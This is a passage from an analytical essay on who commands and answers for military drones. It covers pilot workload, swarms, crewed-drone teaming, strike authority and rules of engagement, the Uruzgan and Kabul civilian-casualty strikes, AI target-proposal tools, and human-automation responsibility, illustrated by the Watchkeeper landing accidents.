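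The real number is lower, because the estimate leaves the pilot no spare time. Five drones need 75 seconds of work in every 75 seconds, so the pilot can never answer the radio or think about the mission. The estimate also assumes that the drones need help one after another. If jamming affects all five at once, the pilot doesn't get to the fifth for a full minute, and at 200 knots it will have flown about 6 kilometres by then.

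Switching between aircraft also takes time. If the pilot needs 10 seconds to remember what a drone was doing before spending 15 seconds on it, the interaction time is 25 seconds. The estimate is then 60 ÷ 25 + 1, or 3.4, which means three drones.

These figures depend heavily on what the drones are doing. Five drones circling over an empty sea might each need a few seconds of attention every ten minutes, but if they were searching a town, two of them could keep one pilot busy. An organisation should base its crew numbers on the worst few minutes it can reasonably expect, because if it plans for the quiet case it will have too few pilots when something goes wrong.

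A pilot with five drones can still be in command of them, but in a different sense, similar to that of the captain who goes to bed after leaving good orders. In the example, each drone flies unwatched for 60 of every 75 seconds, so the pilot cannot prevent a sudden error by any one of them. The pilot can still set routes and heights that keep the drones apart, decide what each will do if it loses its link, and notice when the plan as a whole is failing.

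Commanding an aircraft without direct access to its controls has some precedent. The U.S. Air Force notes that Reaper instructors "do not have immediate access to a set of controls", so the pilot in command must make sure the crew is thoroughly briefed before anyone practises an emergency in flight. However, an instructor watches one aircraft and can speak to the person flying it, whereas a pilot with five drones may have neither advantage.

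It therefore seems reasonable to let a pilot in command refuse an additional aircraft, just as the pilot can refuse a shortened rest. The pilot is the person most likely to know when four aircraft are already too many. If a commander could add drones without the pilot's agreement, the pilot would have more responsibility and be less able to meet it.

### Swarms under British rules

The fan-out estimate assumes that the pilot deals with each aircraft separately. In a swarm, the drones coordinate with one another, so one instruction can move the whole group. One person might direct fifty drones this way, because the attention required depends on how often the group needs a new instruction. This advantage disappears when individual drones need help, since the pilot must then find the faulty one among fifty.

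Britain's Military Aviation Authority treats swarming as a capability rather than a separate category of drone, and permits it in every category, from drones under 250 grams upwards. RA 1600 lists "swarm" among the terms in the Authority's master glossary but does not define it.

The same article lists the people an organisation needs in each category, and a swarm commander is not among them, so the ordinary posts presumably apply. A responsible officer would answer for a swarm of light drones that stays within the limits of the lower categories, and a duty holder would answer for anything riskier. The remote pilot would be in charge of the flight. In the safety checklist for lighter drones, the unit describes any limits on how many drones, and of what types, one pilot might operate. Britain therefore seems to settle the number case by case, through the regulator's letter, rather than by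 a general formula.

This is flexible, but if one pilot directs most of a swarm and a colleague takes over three stray drones, it isn't obvious whether there are now two pilots in charge or one pilot with an assistant. The unit would need to decide this before take-off, because the two people might otherwise steer their drones into each other.

British rules also allow autonomous operations in every category, but they use the term more strictly than most people do. The Military Aviation Authority describes an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene in the drone's flight, emergency procedures aside. The unit must have procedures for whatever the pilot is not directly controlling.

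That is hard to reconcile with the usual European expectation of a pilot in command. *RPAS Pilot-in-Command* quotes specifications from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, under which the pilot in command of a drone should "at all times be able to intervene" in its flight, however much of the mission is programmed in advance. Autonomous flight is the back-up for when the link to the drone is completely lost. The specifications concern how drones fit in with other air traffic, so they need not apply to a swarm over a closed military range. But the British pilot would have to exercise almost all authority over such a swarm before the drones take off.

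### Drones that fly with crewed fighters

The US Air Force is developing drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, to fly alongside its fighters. A Reaper crew can give all its attention to the drone, but a fighter pilot must also fly the fighter.

With the times used above, each drone needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75. If flying the fighter takes half of the pilot's time, 37.5 seconds are left, which is enough for two drones. In a dogfight, the pilot might not have time for any. Fighter pilots will be able to direct several drones only if each drone needs much less attention, which means automating more of its decisions.

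The Air Force has been considering for some years how to divide the work. The U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Next Generation Air Dominance* examined ways of allocating functions between the pilot and artificial intelligence. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses where to direct these aircraft from and predicts that war games and exercises will test airmen both on the ground and in the air.

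Those tests are now under way. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California, in which the YFQ-44A's future operators flew a series of sorties with it to help work out tactics and procedures. According to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, near-term plans included more demonstrations in which an F-22 fighter controls a stand-in drone, followed by flights of the real drones with crewed aircraft. The Air Force also aimed to choose by the end of 2026 which aircraft and autonomy software to produce.

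The public rules do not yet settle who is legally the pilot of one of these drones. War on the Rocks reports that Air Force headquarters is changing its flying publications to accommodate them, and that Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of flying manuals. The article's author has reviewed the drafts, but the Air Force does not seem to have published them. The Reaper's manuals also come in three volumes, on training, evaluation and operating procedures, and the third covers when a crew must identify its pilot in command. If the new set follows the same pattern, the answer is most likely to be in its third volume.

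Until then, existing rules give some clues. The general manual applies to large drones, and the Air Force names a pilot in command even for a flying target, so a Collaborative Combat Aircraft would probably have one too. When a small drone is launched from another aircraft, the Department of the Air Force requires the crew of that aircraft to follow its manuals on using the drone and training for it. By analogy, a fighter pilot might command the drones that accompany the fighter, but the analogy is not very strong because a Collaborative Combat Aircraft takes off from a runway and is much larger than a drone that fits in a launch tube.

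Suppose that a fighter pilot is directing a drone 40 kilometres ahead of her, and its engine begins to overheat. She wants it to stay for five more minutes, because it is watching for enemy aircraft. There are at least two ways to assign command:

- **The fighter pilot is in command.** She decides whether to risk the engine, and she answers for the result. But she is busy, and she may know much less about the engine than a specialist on the ground.
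- **A pilot on the ground is in command.** He can watch the engine properly and order the drone home. The fighter pilot then directs the mission without having the last word on safety, much as an operational commander does with a Reaper.

The second arrangement seems better while the link to the ground is working, since it keeps the safety decision away from the person who most wants the drone to stay. It works badly if the enemy jams the link, because the pilot in command could not reach the drone and the fighter pilot, who could, would have no authority over its safety. Command could then pass to the fighter pilot, but she would be taking over a faulty aircraft in the middle of a fight, without the briefing that a Reaper pilot gets.

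A workable rule would probably have to settle who is in command before take-off. The ground pilot could be in command as long as he has a link to the drone, and a named fighter pilot could take over if he loses it. If she also loses the link, the drone could follow a planned route home, which everyone in the formation would need to know. The U.S. Air Force already requires something similar before Reapers take part in air-to-air training. The briefing must cover the lost-link route, and that route must stay clear of the other aircraft.

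It is also unclear what the fighter pilot will be able to override. The pilot will presumably be able to change the drone's mission, for example by calling it back or giving it a new area to search. Overriding the software that stops it from hitting the ground or another aircraft is a separate power, as is approving the release of weapons. A pilot who can only choose from a list of tasks, and whose instructions the drone may reject as unsafe, does not have final authority over its operation in the ordinary sense. The Air Force does not appear to have published a list of which of these powers the pilot will have.

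Australia's equivalent is the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there to fly with crewed aircraft. The Royal Australian Air Force asks readers of its study page on the American YFQ-44A to examine command arrangements for such teams. Because the page concerns the American aircraft, it does not show who commands an MQ-28 or whether Australia has decided. The unit operating the MQ-28 would presumably have an accountable manager, as Australian regulations require, but that person is not the pilot of a particular flight.

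A pilot with full power to override a drone must still know when to use it. If a Reaper's controls move without a command from the crew, the U.S. Air Force requires the crew to abandon the mission, even if the aircraft then behaves normally. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft, however, is supposed to make moves that nobody commanded. War on the Rocks argues that guidance which treats every unexpected behaviour as an error would waste much of the value of such aircraft. That may be right, but a fighter pilot then can't rely on the Reaper crew's simplest warning sign, an uncommanded movement. When the drone turns sharply left, she has to work out whether it has detected a missile or developed a fault, and she may have only a few seconds to do so.

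## Who answers for a strike

A drone crew rarely decides on its own to attack. Permission to fire usually comes down a chain of command that starts with the President, and the US military has no separate chain for drones. In a letter that Manes (2010) submitted to a court, a Defense Department lawyer wrote that weapons fired by drones are generally "treated identically to weapons fired by other aircraft".

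### How permission to fire reaches the crew

The President and the Defense Secretary decide whom the armed forces may fight, where, and which attacks need their own approval. After an American submarine sank an Iranian frigate in March 2026, the former Navy lawyer Mark Nevitt said in WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026) that the attack was probably planned in advance. If so, he said, approval would be "held at a pretty high level", with General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Defense Secretary Hegseth. For many other targets, the President and the Secretary delegate strike authority to the regional commander, who can often delegate it further. Anyone who delegates it should check that the next person down has clear limits and the staff and information to keep to them.

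Commanders pass these limits down as rules of engagement. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) describes these rules as the main way American commanders control the use of force. They are rooted in the laws of war but also serve political and military aims. In Afghanistan, troops could attack people who showed "hostile intent", which meant a threat of imminent force. They first needed "positive identification", or reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one.

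The American definition of "imminent" was loose. From 2005, the word did "not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and people at any level could judge whether a threat was imminent. Commanders could add stricter limits. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive in 2009 to reduce civilian deaths, partly by limiting attacks on homes.

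Quite a junior officer may hold the authority to order a strike. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory based on a US Army investigation, reports that in 2010 the leader of a special forces team could order an attack on vehicles in open country if they posed an imminent threat to his troops. He needed higher approval to attack a "high-value individual" on the military's target list. Such a commander can leave others to gather evidence and communicate with the aircraft's crew, but must personally decide whether the target is lawful and whether the attack is likely to do excessive harm to civilians.

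A controller on the ground then gives the aircraft a standard nine-line briefing, which includes where the target is and what it looks like, and clears the crew to fire. The controller acts on the commander's decision and cannot make it for him, but must check that the commander had the authority to make it. The controller in the 2010 case said that, without higher approval, he would have had to refuse an order to clear an attack on a high-value individual.

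Finally, the crew must check that it is aiming at the target in the briefing and that nobody else has come into view. It can't leave this to the commander, who may not be able to see the target. A pilot has the right to refuse an unlawful shot as well as an unsafe flight. At Creech, a safety observer could join the crew before an attack, partly to make sure it complied with the rules of engagement.

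### When expected civilian deaths move the decision up

Before a planned strike, analysts who have qualified on a five-day course estimate how many civilians it might kill. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set out the method, and later editions have updated it. Analysts check the target against a list of places that forces should not attack, such as hospitals and schools. According to Defense Daily, they then compare the likely effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce the harm.

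For years, many commanders also had a casualty cut-off. If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than that number, they could not approve it themselves. Suppose a commander's cut-off is three, and analysts expect a large bomb on a weapons store to kill five civilians next door. The commander can ask a superior to approve the strike. If the analysts find that a smaller bomb would probably kill two, the commander can approve that strike alone.

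The cut-off therefore determined both who would answer for a strike and how much harm the strike might do. Like the American risk categories for aircraft faults, it gave busy people a reason to prefer the lower estimate. The US military dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that commanders had lost a "forcing mechanism" for discussing how many civilian deaths were acceptable. A separate US military review process for sensitive targets can send a decision to the Defense Secretary or the President even if analysts expect few deaths.

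All of this depends on knowing who the civilians are. If analysts mistake a family for fighters, the family does not count towards the estimate, and the decision stays at the lower level. Both of the following cases went wrong in this way.

### The convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team landed with 30 Afghan soldiers and police at Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. The team intercepted radio calls for the Taliban to gather and attack them. An American gunship spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, heading towards the village. When the gunship ran low on fuel, a Predator crew at Creech took over watching the vehicles.

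The vehicles, eventually three, carried more than 30 civilians. According to Holder, the passengers were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety. At 8:46 a.m., two Kiowa helicopters destroyed the vehicles on the team commander's orders. Village elders identified 23 dead, while American investigators counted 15 or 16.

The commander could not see the vehicles. Other people knew things that might have changed his mind, as the evidence collected by Gregory shows:

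| Who | What they knew or believed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Image analysts in Florida | There were children near the vehicles, which later seemed to be leaving the area | Told the Predator crew, but could not speak to the controller |
| Predator crew in Nevada | What the analysts had reported, which they often doubted | Passed on some reports, weakened others and left one out |
| Team commander and controller at Khod | The Taliban were gathering, and the vehicles seemed to be part of an attack | Ordered and cleared the strike |
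| Headquarters in Kandahar | The vehicles were far away, and a military lawyer saw no grounds for a strike | Planned to stop and search the vehicles |
| Senior headquarters at Bagram | Its commander wrongly thought the vehicles were getting closer | Pressed Kandahar for a strike |
| Helicopter crews | They thought the troops at Khod were already in a fight | Fired |

The analysts' warning about children got weaker as it was passed on. They first reported "at least one child" and then two. The Predator pilot told the controller about two "possible children", who were later described as one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous. The analysts also wrote that the vehicles were too far from the troops to be "flanking" them (moving round to attack from the side), but the crew never passed this on. When investigators asked the controller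 what the convoy could have done to avoid the attack, he said it could have travelled north.

The headquarters in Kandahar had a better plan but no quick way to tell the commander. His satellite phone was probably off to save the battery, so headquarters would have had to text the Predator crew in Nevada, who would have radioed the controller, who would have asked the commander to switch it on. The commander insisted that he reported the coming strike to Kandahar 15 to 25 minutes beforehand. An officer there insisted that headquarters would have stopped the strike if it had known. Investigators could not settle the question from the logs they received, which had no reports from the team after 6:50 a.m.

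Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found fault at several levels. He called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He found that the command posts had failed to give the team's commander the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile, and that the commander did not clearly understand who was in them. McHale found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement, but he thought the strike went against the intent of McChrystal's directive.

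McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). A letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career. McChrystal also asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew.

### The car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children. Ahmadi was an aid worker for the American charity Nutrition and Education International.

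A strike cell in Qatar had the job of stopping attacks on the evacuation, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. It had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch, and wrongly concluded that Ahmadi's Corolla was that car. It watched him drive around the city for about eight hours before the strike. The cell therefore both identified the target and carried out the attack. The Pentagon does not seem to have named the officer who approved the strike.

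The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and reviewed the intelligence and communications. His report is classified, but he described his findings to reporters. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that investigators found evidence, which the people conducting the strike had missed, that children were at the site two minutes before the launch.

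Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. He recommended no discipline but left the decision to commanders, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

### Where accountability went

The Uruzgan strike fits the rule about delegation fairly well. The team's commander ordered it, but McChrystal also punished higher-level leaders, who still had a duty to support and supervise the commander after he received strike authority.

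Like the ship's captain in the earlier example, the senior officers in Kandahar were asleep. That was no fault in itself, but they had left the night shift, the most dangerous part of the day, to a captain with three weeks in the job and little training. His commanding officer later described him as "barely adequate". The captain watched the situation develop for hours without waking any of the senior officers, although the director of the operations centre thought it had met the criteria for waking him. Much of the blame belongs to whoever gave the captain the job and left him without help.

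The rule worked less well between services. The team's commander had not chosen the Predator crew and could not check its work, because he had no video of his own. The crew belonged to a different chain of command, which is presumably why McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate it. The commander held strike authority, so he answered for a decision that depended heavily on people outside his command.

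Accountability for the Kabul strike was spread across many people. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, said publicly that he was fully responsible, which is the kind of statement the rule calls for, but he faced no obvious consequences. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes the investigator, Said, describing the failure as an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved".

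A process can fail even if everyone in it does fairly well. Suppose a doubt must pass through five people in turn to reach the commander, and each passes it on nine times out of ten. The doubt will reach the commander only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). None of the five has performed badly enough to deserve much blame, but whoever decided that the message should go through five people should have to explain why.

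### Whether to punish an honest mistake

The military punished no one over the Kabul strike, mainly because it judged that the people involved had acted in good faith on the information they had. "It was an honest mistake," Said told reporters, according to The New Arab. Overt Defense's *No Disciplinary Measures Recommended Over Mistaken Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) reported that he also thought it was "not unreasonable" to mistake Ahmadi's car for the one in the intelligence. Days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American troops and many Afghans, and the strike cell believed it had to prevent another attack.

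Another, more general argument for leniency is that officers who expect punishment for every mistake may hide their mistakes from investigators. They may also hesitate to fire when their troops really are in danger, and that delay can cause deaths too.

Critics reply that good faith is too low a standard. The Intercept (2021) argued that the evidence behind strikes like this one is often "razor thin". The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an American campaign group, called for changes to targeting policy. The Pentagon has released only a one-page summary, so people outside the military cannot easily check whether the mistake was reasonable.

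Holder makes a deeper criticism. Drawing on the Uruzgan transcripts, he argues that the Predator crew and the others were so busy establishing that a strike would comply with the rules that they did not seriously consider whether the passengers were civilians. They looked for weapons, adult men and movements they could call "tactical" because they needed these to justify an attack. He does not accuse them of lying. He acknowledges that he studied only one incident, so he cannot show that other crews behave the same way. But if he is right even about Uruzgan, a finding that nobody broke the rules is not very reassuring.

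The critics are right that the military has options between a criminal trial and doing nothing. The US Navy has dismissed captains without a conviction, and General Fogleman imposed flying bans after the Black Hawk shootdown without one. It is odd that a captain can lose his command over a damaged ship when nobody in the chain of command for the Kabul strike lost theirs over ten deaths. The military could be lenient with junior people who make honest mistakes and still remove whoever was in charge of a process that failed this badly.

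The two cases also suggest that investigators find it easier to blame people for withholding information than for sharing a mistake. In Uruzgan, they could point to a message from the analysts that never reached the controller. In Kabul, as far as the public findings show, nearly everyone believed the same wrong thing. Said recommended changes to strike procedures, including giving someone the job of challenging the identification. That would help prevent such mistakes and give investigators a specific person to question if one occurred.

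### Looser limits since 2025

*The US built a blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* reports that since 2025 the Trump administration has lowered the level at which officials can authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of people and places they can attack. Its sources are more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, nearly all anonymous, whom Allam interviewed. The administration does not appear to have published an order setting out the new levels. Hegseth has said that American forces are attacking Iran with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement", as quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*.

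Senior commanders who delegate strike authority still answer for the strikes, but they have fewer chances to catch a mistake beforehand because they no longer see each case.

Hegseth has also cut most of the staff who worked on reducing civilian harm. About 200 people had been assigned to this work, some of them in the regional commands. They helped the people who approved strikes understand who lived near a target, but did not approve strikes themselves. Early in 2025, Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the programme, and none supported abolishing it, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Hegseth made the cuts even though Central Command had warned that they would increase the risk of "target misidentification".

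Commanders who lose staff against their own advice have a reasonable excuse for some of the mistakes that follow, because they can't be expected to know what those staff would have told them. More of the responsibility should fall on the person who made the cuts. The memos from the American commanders may end up serving the same purpose as a British duty holder's formal objection.

On the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed almost 170 people, most of them children. The weapon was not a drone, but the mistake was similar to the one in Uruzgan. Defence officials said in Recently Heard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* that the US government had intelligence that the building, once used by Iran's military, had become a school, but that this never reached the people who planned the strike. The staff Hegseth cut might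 not have caught the mistake, though checking a building's current use was the sort of work they did.

The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2026 that the cuts may have broken laws meant to protect civilians. Rose (2026) reports in *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* that lawmakers have made the same complaint. By the summer, the Pentagon was considering restoring up to half of the posts.

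It has also become harder to find out what happened after a strike. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a database on civilian harm. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but that count left out everyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026).

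### When software proposes the target

Turse reports that the Pentagon has built an AI assistant to speed up the work of the remaining civilian-protection staff. The assistant is different from software that proposes targets, such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which can search drone video and other intelligence for things that look like military targets.

When a tool only proposes targets, strike authority stays with the commander, who still has to approve each attack. In principle, the commander answers for the attack just as if a human analyst had suggested the target.

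How carefully a commander can check proposed targets depends on how many there are. Suppose a tool proposes 100 targets a day and a commander needs 15 minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 25 hours. The commander can reject most of them unread, delegate the checking, or spend less time on each. At five minutes each, the work takes a little over eight hours, but five minutes may not be long enough to notice that a building has become a school.

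Accuracy can make this worse, because if 95 of the 100 proposals are right, the commander will get used to agreeing, and the five mistakes will look much like the rest. The Predator crew in Uruzgan had analysts who told them they were wrong, but a commander who receives a target from software may have nobody to point out a mistake unless the analysts have time to examine the evidence separately.

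It would be unfair to blame a missed mistake entirely on a commander who had five minutes to find it. Whoever decides how many targets a headquarters should approve each day, and how many people check them, should answer for that decision too.

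## Handing a task to a machine: when authority and responsibility come apart

A commander who approves targets proposed by software still makes the decision. On an unmanned aircraft, however, the computer may decide when to turn, when to abandon a landing and whether the wheels have touched the ground without involving a person, even though the crew is responsible for the flight.

### Whether this is delegation at all

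The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, describes autonomy in terms of command in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), as the result of "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which may then act within set bounds. The study's definition excludes machines that only follow fixed rules, as a Reaper does on its lost-link route. An autonomous machine must put together its own courses of action before choosing among them.

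Sending out an autonomous machine is partly like delegating, because whoever sends it sets its limits, does not approve each action and still has to answer for the result. But when an officer delegates to another officer, the second officer also has to answer. For example, if somebody slips across a bridge, the commander can question a sentry posted there, but has nobody there to question if a motion sensor was installed instead.

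The rule about delegation assumes that the delegate understands what the commander wants, can object, reports back and has something to lose. Machines meet these conditions to very different degrees.

The Defense Science Board suggests giving people a history of a machine's training, much as an officer uses rank and a service record to judge what to expect of a new arrival. That history would help a commander judge what the machine can do, but it would not make the machine more careful, because a machine has nothing to lose.

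Understanding between people and machines is also a serious problem. The board attributes many airliner accidents of the 1990s to crews and computers pursuing different goals. A crew might be trying to follow the glide slope, the descent path to the runway, while the flight computer was executing a go-around, breaking off the landing and climbing away. In 2016, the board listed machines that understand intent among the capabilities that "may be available long term". Software has improved a great deal since then, but the drones in the accidents below had no such capability.

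A machine can reject some bad commands. Before the British Army's Watchkeeper drone receives a flight command, a computer on the ground checks that the command would keep the aircraft clear of high ground, inside its airspace and within gliding distance of an emergency landing place. But the computer can reject only the kinds of mistake that its designers listed in advance, whereas General Ridgway could see without such a list that dropping his division on Rome was a bad plan.

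The board asks that people be able to see what the machine is doing, anticipate what it will do next, step in to correct it, and find out afterwards why it acted as it did. A drone sends its crew readings all the time, but even accurate readings may meet only the first of these demands.

A commander who hands a task to a machine is in effect using it to carry out decisions that its designers made earlier, so "delegation" is a misleading name for this. For example, somebody chose what a drone's computer would treat as a touchdown years before the drone comes in to land. The share of responsibility that a human subordinate would have held therefore belongs mostly to those who designed, tested and approved the machine, and to whoever decided to use it in that day's conditions. However, few of these people are in the control station when something goes wrong.

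### What researchers learned from airliners

Airline pilots met this problem before drone crews did. Charles Billings, a physician who studied cockpits for NASA, began *Aviation Automation* (1997) from the fact that the pilot remains responsible for the safety of the flight, however much the computers do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pilots who are responsible for a flight must be in command of it.
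2. To be in command, they must be involved in what is happening.
3. To be involved, they must be informed about what the automation is doing.
4. They can be informed only if they can monitor the automation and predict it.

C: Therefore, designers must build automation that pilots can monitor and predict.

Billings meant this as advice to designers, but it also applies to judging pilots. A pilot who had no way of knowing what the automation was about to do was not really in command at that moment, and it is unfair to judge him or her as if he or she had been in full control.

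David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, described a double bind for a pilot who will answer for the outcome but suspects that a computer's recommendation is wrong. If there is an accident, the pilot will be blamed either for following the computer when he should have known better or for overruling it when he should have trusted it. The computer may have no formal authority, but overruling it is risky enough that pilots often defer to it.

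In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (2012), Frank Flemisch and colleagues distinguished the ability to control a vehicle, the authority to control it, actual control, and responsibility, and argued that the four should stay in proportion. Nobody should have authority without the ability to use it, or more responsibility than their ability and authority can support. The balance can change within seconds. A pilot who takes over from a failing autopilot receives control at once but may need much longer to work out what the aircraft is doing, and in the meantime has responsibility and control without much ability.

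In *Measuring Human–Automation Function Allocation* (2014), Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh give engineers a way to count mismatches between authority and responsibility. They treat a flight as a list of functions and ask who carries out each one and who is responsible for the outcome. When the machine carries out a function but a human is responsible for the outcome, there is a mismatch, and the human has to monitor the machine.

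Monitoring automated tasks is work, though a plan for a new system may leave it out. Suppose a pilot spends 60 seconds of every minute on ten small tasks. Engineers automate all ten, but the pilot is still responsible for them and needs three seconds to check each one. Checking then takes 30 seconds of every minute, half the original workload, and is duller than doing the tasks.

### An automatic landing, function by function

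Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone that weighs up to 500 kilograms and has a wingspan of about 11 metres. Thales UK is the prime contractor. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry into an Accident Involving a Watchkeeper Unmanned Aircraft* (2016), the aircraft's management system has "full authoritative control" of its flying controls. The crew controls the aircraft only indirectly, by sending commands.

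The landing begins at a "connect point" on the approach, where the drone lowers its flaps, slows from 65 knots to about 55 and switches on two laser altimeters to measure its height precisely. It then descends towards the runway at an angle of three degrees, and halves that angle at a height of seven metres. At one metre, the computer starts monitoring the drone's movements to detect touchdown, when the main wheels jolt the aircraft upwards on impact and the nose then drops. After checking for a bounce, the computer lowers the nose to press the front wheel on to the runway and sets the engine to idle, and a cable stops the aircraft.

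The following table loosely applies the method of Pritchett and her colleagues to this landing. "The crew" means the pilot and the captain, who sits behind the pilot.

| Function | Who acts | Who answers | Monitoring needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the route and touchdown point | The crew | The crew | None beyond the ground computer's checks |
| Holding speed, height and direction | The computer | The crew | Compare the readings with the plan |
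| Breaking off a bad approach | The computer, or the crew with an abort key | The crew | Notice a missing or unnecessary abort |
| Switching off an automatic abort | The crew | The crew | Watch for the danger that the computer will now ignore |
| Recognising a touchdown | The computer | The crew | Compare the computer's status with an independent height |
| Lowering the nose and idling the engine | The computer | The crew | Stop it if the aircraft is still flying |
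| Choosing the test for a touchdown | Thales's engineers | Thales and the type airworthiness authority | Look for wrong results across the fleet |

Some of this monitoring is practical. A crew has about a minute between the connect point and the runway, long enough to notice that the drone is too fast or too far to one side.

The crew has the authority to abort a landing until impact, but it cannot use that authority in time if the computer wrongly registers a touchdown at a height of 23 feet (7 metres). The computer will then push the drone's nose down in mid-air. An object dropped from that height hits the ground in about 1.2 seconds. In that time, a crew member would have to notice the false status, understand it and press the abort key, and the drone would have to receive the command and recover.

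Overrides make this harder. In bad conditions, the crew can tell the computer in advance to ignore certain reasons for breaking off a landing. "Master Override" makes it ignore all of them except the crew's own abort command. The Defence Safety Authority noted that the names of two individual overrides were swapped, a "known problem". To make the computer ignore false warnings of being too close to the ground, a crew had to select "Altitude Deviation", so it would not have been well informed by Billings's standard.

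### The drones that landed in mid-air

On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew from UAV Tactical Systems, a company that Thales had set up with the Israeli manufacturer Elbit, was landing Watchkeeper WK031 at West Wales Airport. The crew had taken precautions because of the weather, including using Master Override. According to FlightGlobal, the drone's system registered a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up, and the aircraft pitched into the ground. The investigators traced this error partly to the crew's precautions, but the crew had used a feature that the designers provided for difficult landings.

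The head of the Military Aviation Authority issued safety advice about Watchkeeper in February 2015, and the Army resumed flying the following month. The Army lost another Watchkeeper, WK006, in a very similar way on 2 November. This time, the official narrative makes fairly clear what the crew knew.

The flight was a training sortie from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. At take-off, visibility was 150 metres in fog. The captain thought this was an excellent chance to show two recent graduates what the radar could do through cloud. Both were on an accelerated instructor programme because the Army needed people to teach a course starting in January. The crew said they had checked the release to service for weather limits before they left.

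When they came back, the ground radar that normally guides the landing was out of order, so the drone had to rely on satellite navigation. The crew selected the misnamed override, as their reference cards instructed. Then the sequence ran like this:

- **15:38.** The drone reached the connect point and soon broke off its approach, with a caution on the screen that read "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT". The crew repeated the command to land. The drone flew off towards the start of its recovery route, so the crew aborted the landing by hand.
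- **15:42.** The drone tried again and broke off again, with the same caution.
- **15:45.** After talking to the officer who had authorised the flight, a civilian contractor with far more Watchkeeper experience than anyone in the crew, they selected Master Override.
- **15:49.** The drone passed the connect point and continued towards the runway. Sixty-two seconds later, after pitching down from 23 feet, it hit the ground at an angle of about 35 degrees.

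Nobody was hurt. The caution can't have helped the crew much. The inquiry reproduces a list of the reasons the computer breaks off a landing, and the caution's name isn't on it. The crew had been told twice that something was wrong, but not clearly what it was.

The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) quotes the investigators' finding that "flawed VMSC software logic was a Causal Factor". The VMSC, the drone's main computer, had registered a landing while the drone was still in the air and carried out its post-landing actions. It had also begun using the laser altimeters without comparing their readings with the height from air pressure or satellite navigation.

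The one-metre threshold should have prevented this, but it depended on the lasers. The Army already knew that cloud under the aircraft could set off false ground-proximity warnings. With Master Override selected, the computer would also start checking for touchdown at 20 metres if the laser readings failed or disagreed. A crew that selected it to land the aircraft could therefore unintentionally let the computer start checking much too early.

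A switch on the main wheels would have provided an independent check. A prototype had one, as did Watchkeeper's predecessor, the Hermes 450, but some of the switches had failed. The Army wanted a drone that could use rough landing strips, where the switch was more likely to break, so Thales replaced it with the software test. Watchkeeper has a switch on its nose wheel that keeps the radar and a powerful laser from operating on the ground, but the computer does not use it to recognise a landing.

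Each of these decisions was reasonable by itself, but the people who made them were not there when WK006 approached in fog. The crew who were there faced a version of Woods's double bind. The drone might circle until it ran out of fuel if they left the automatic aborts on, but switching them off would remove the protection against whatever had caused the first two aborts.

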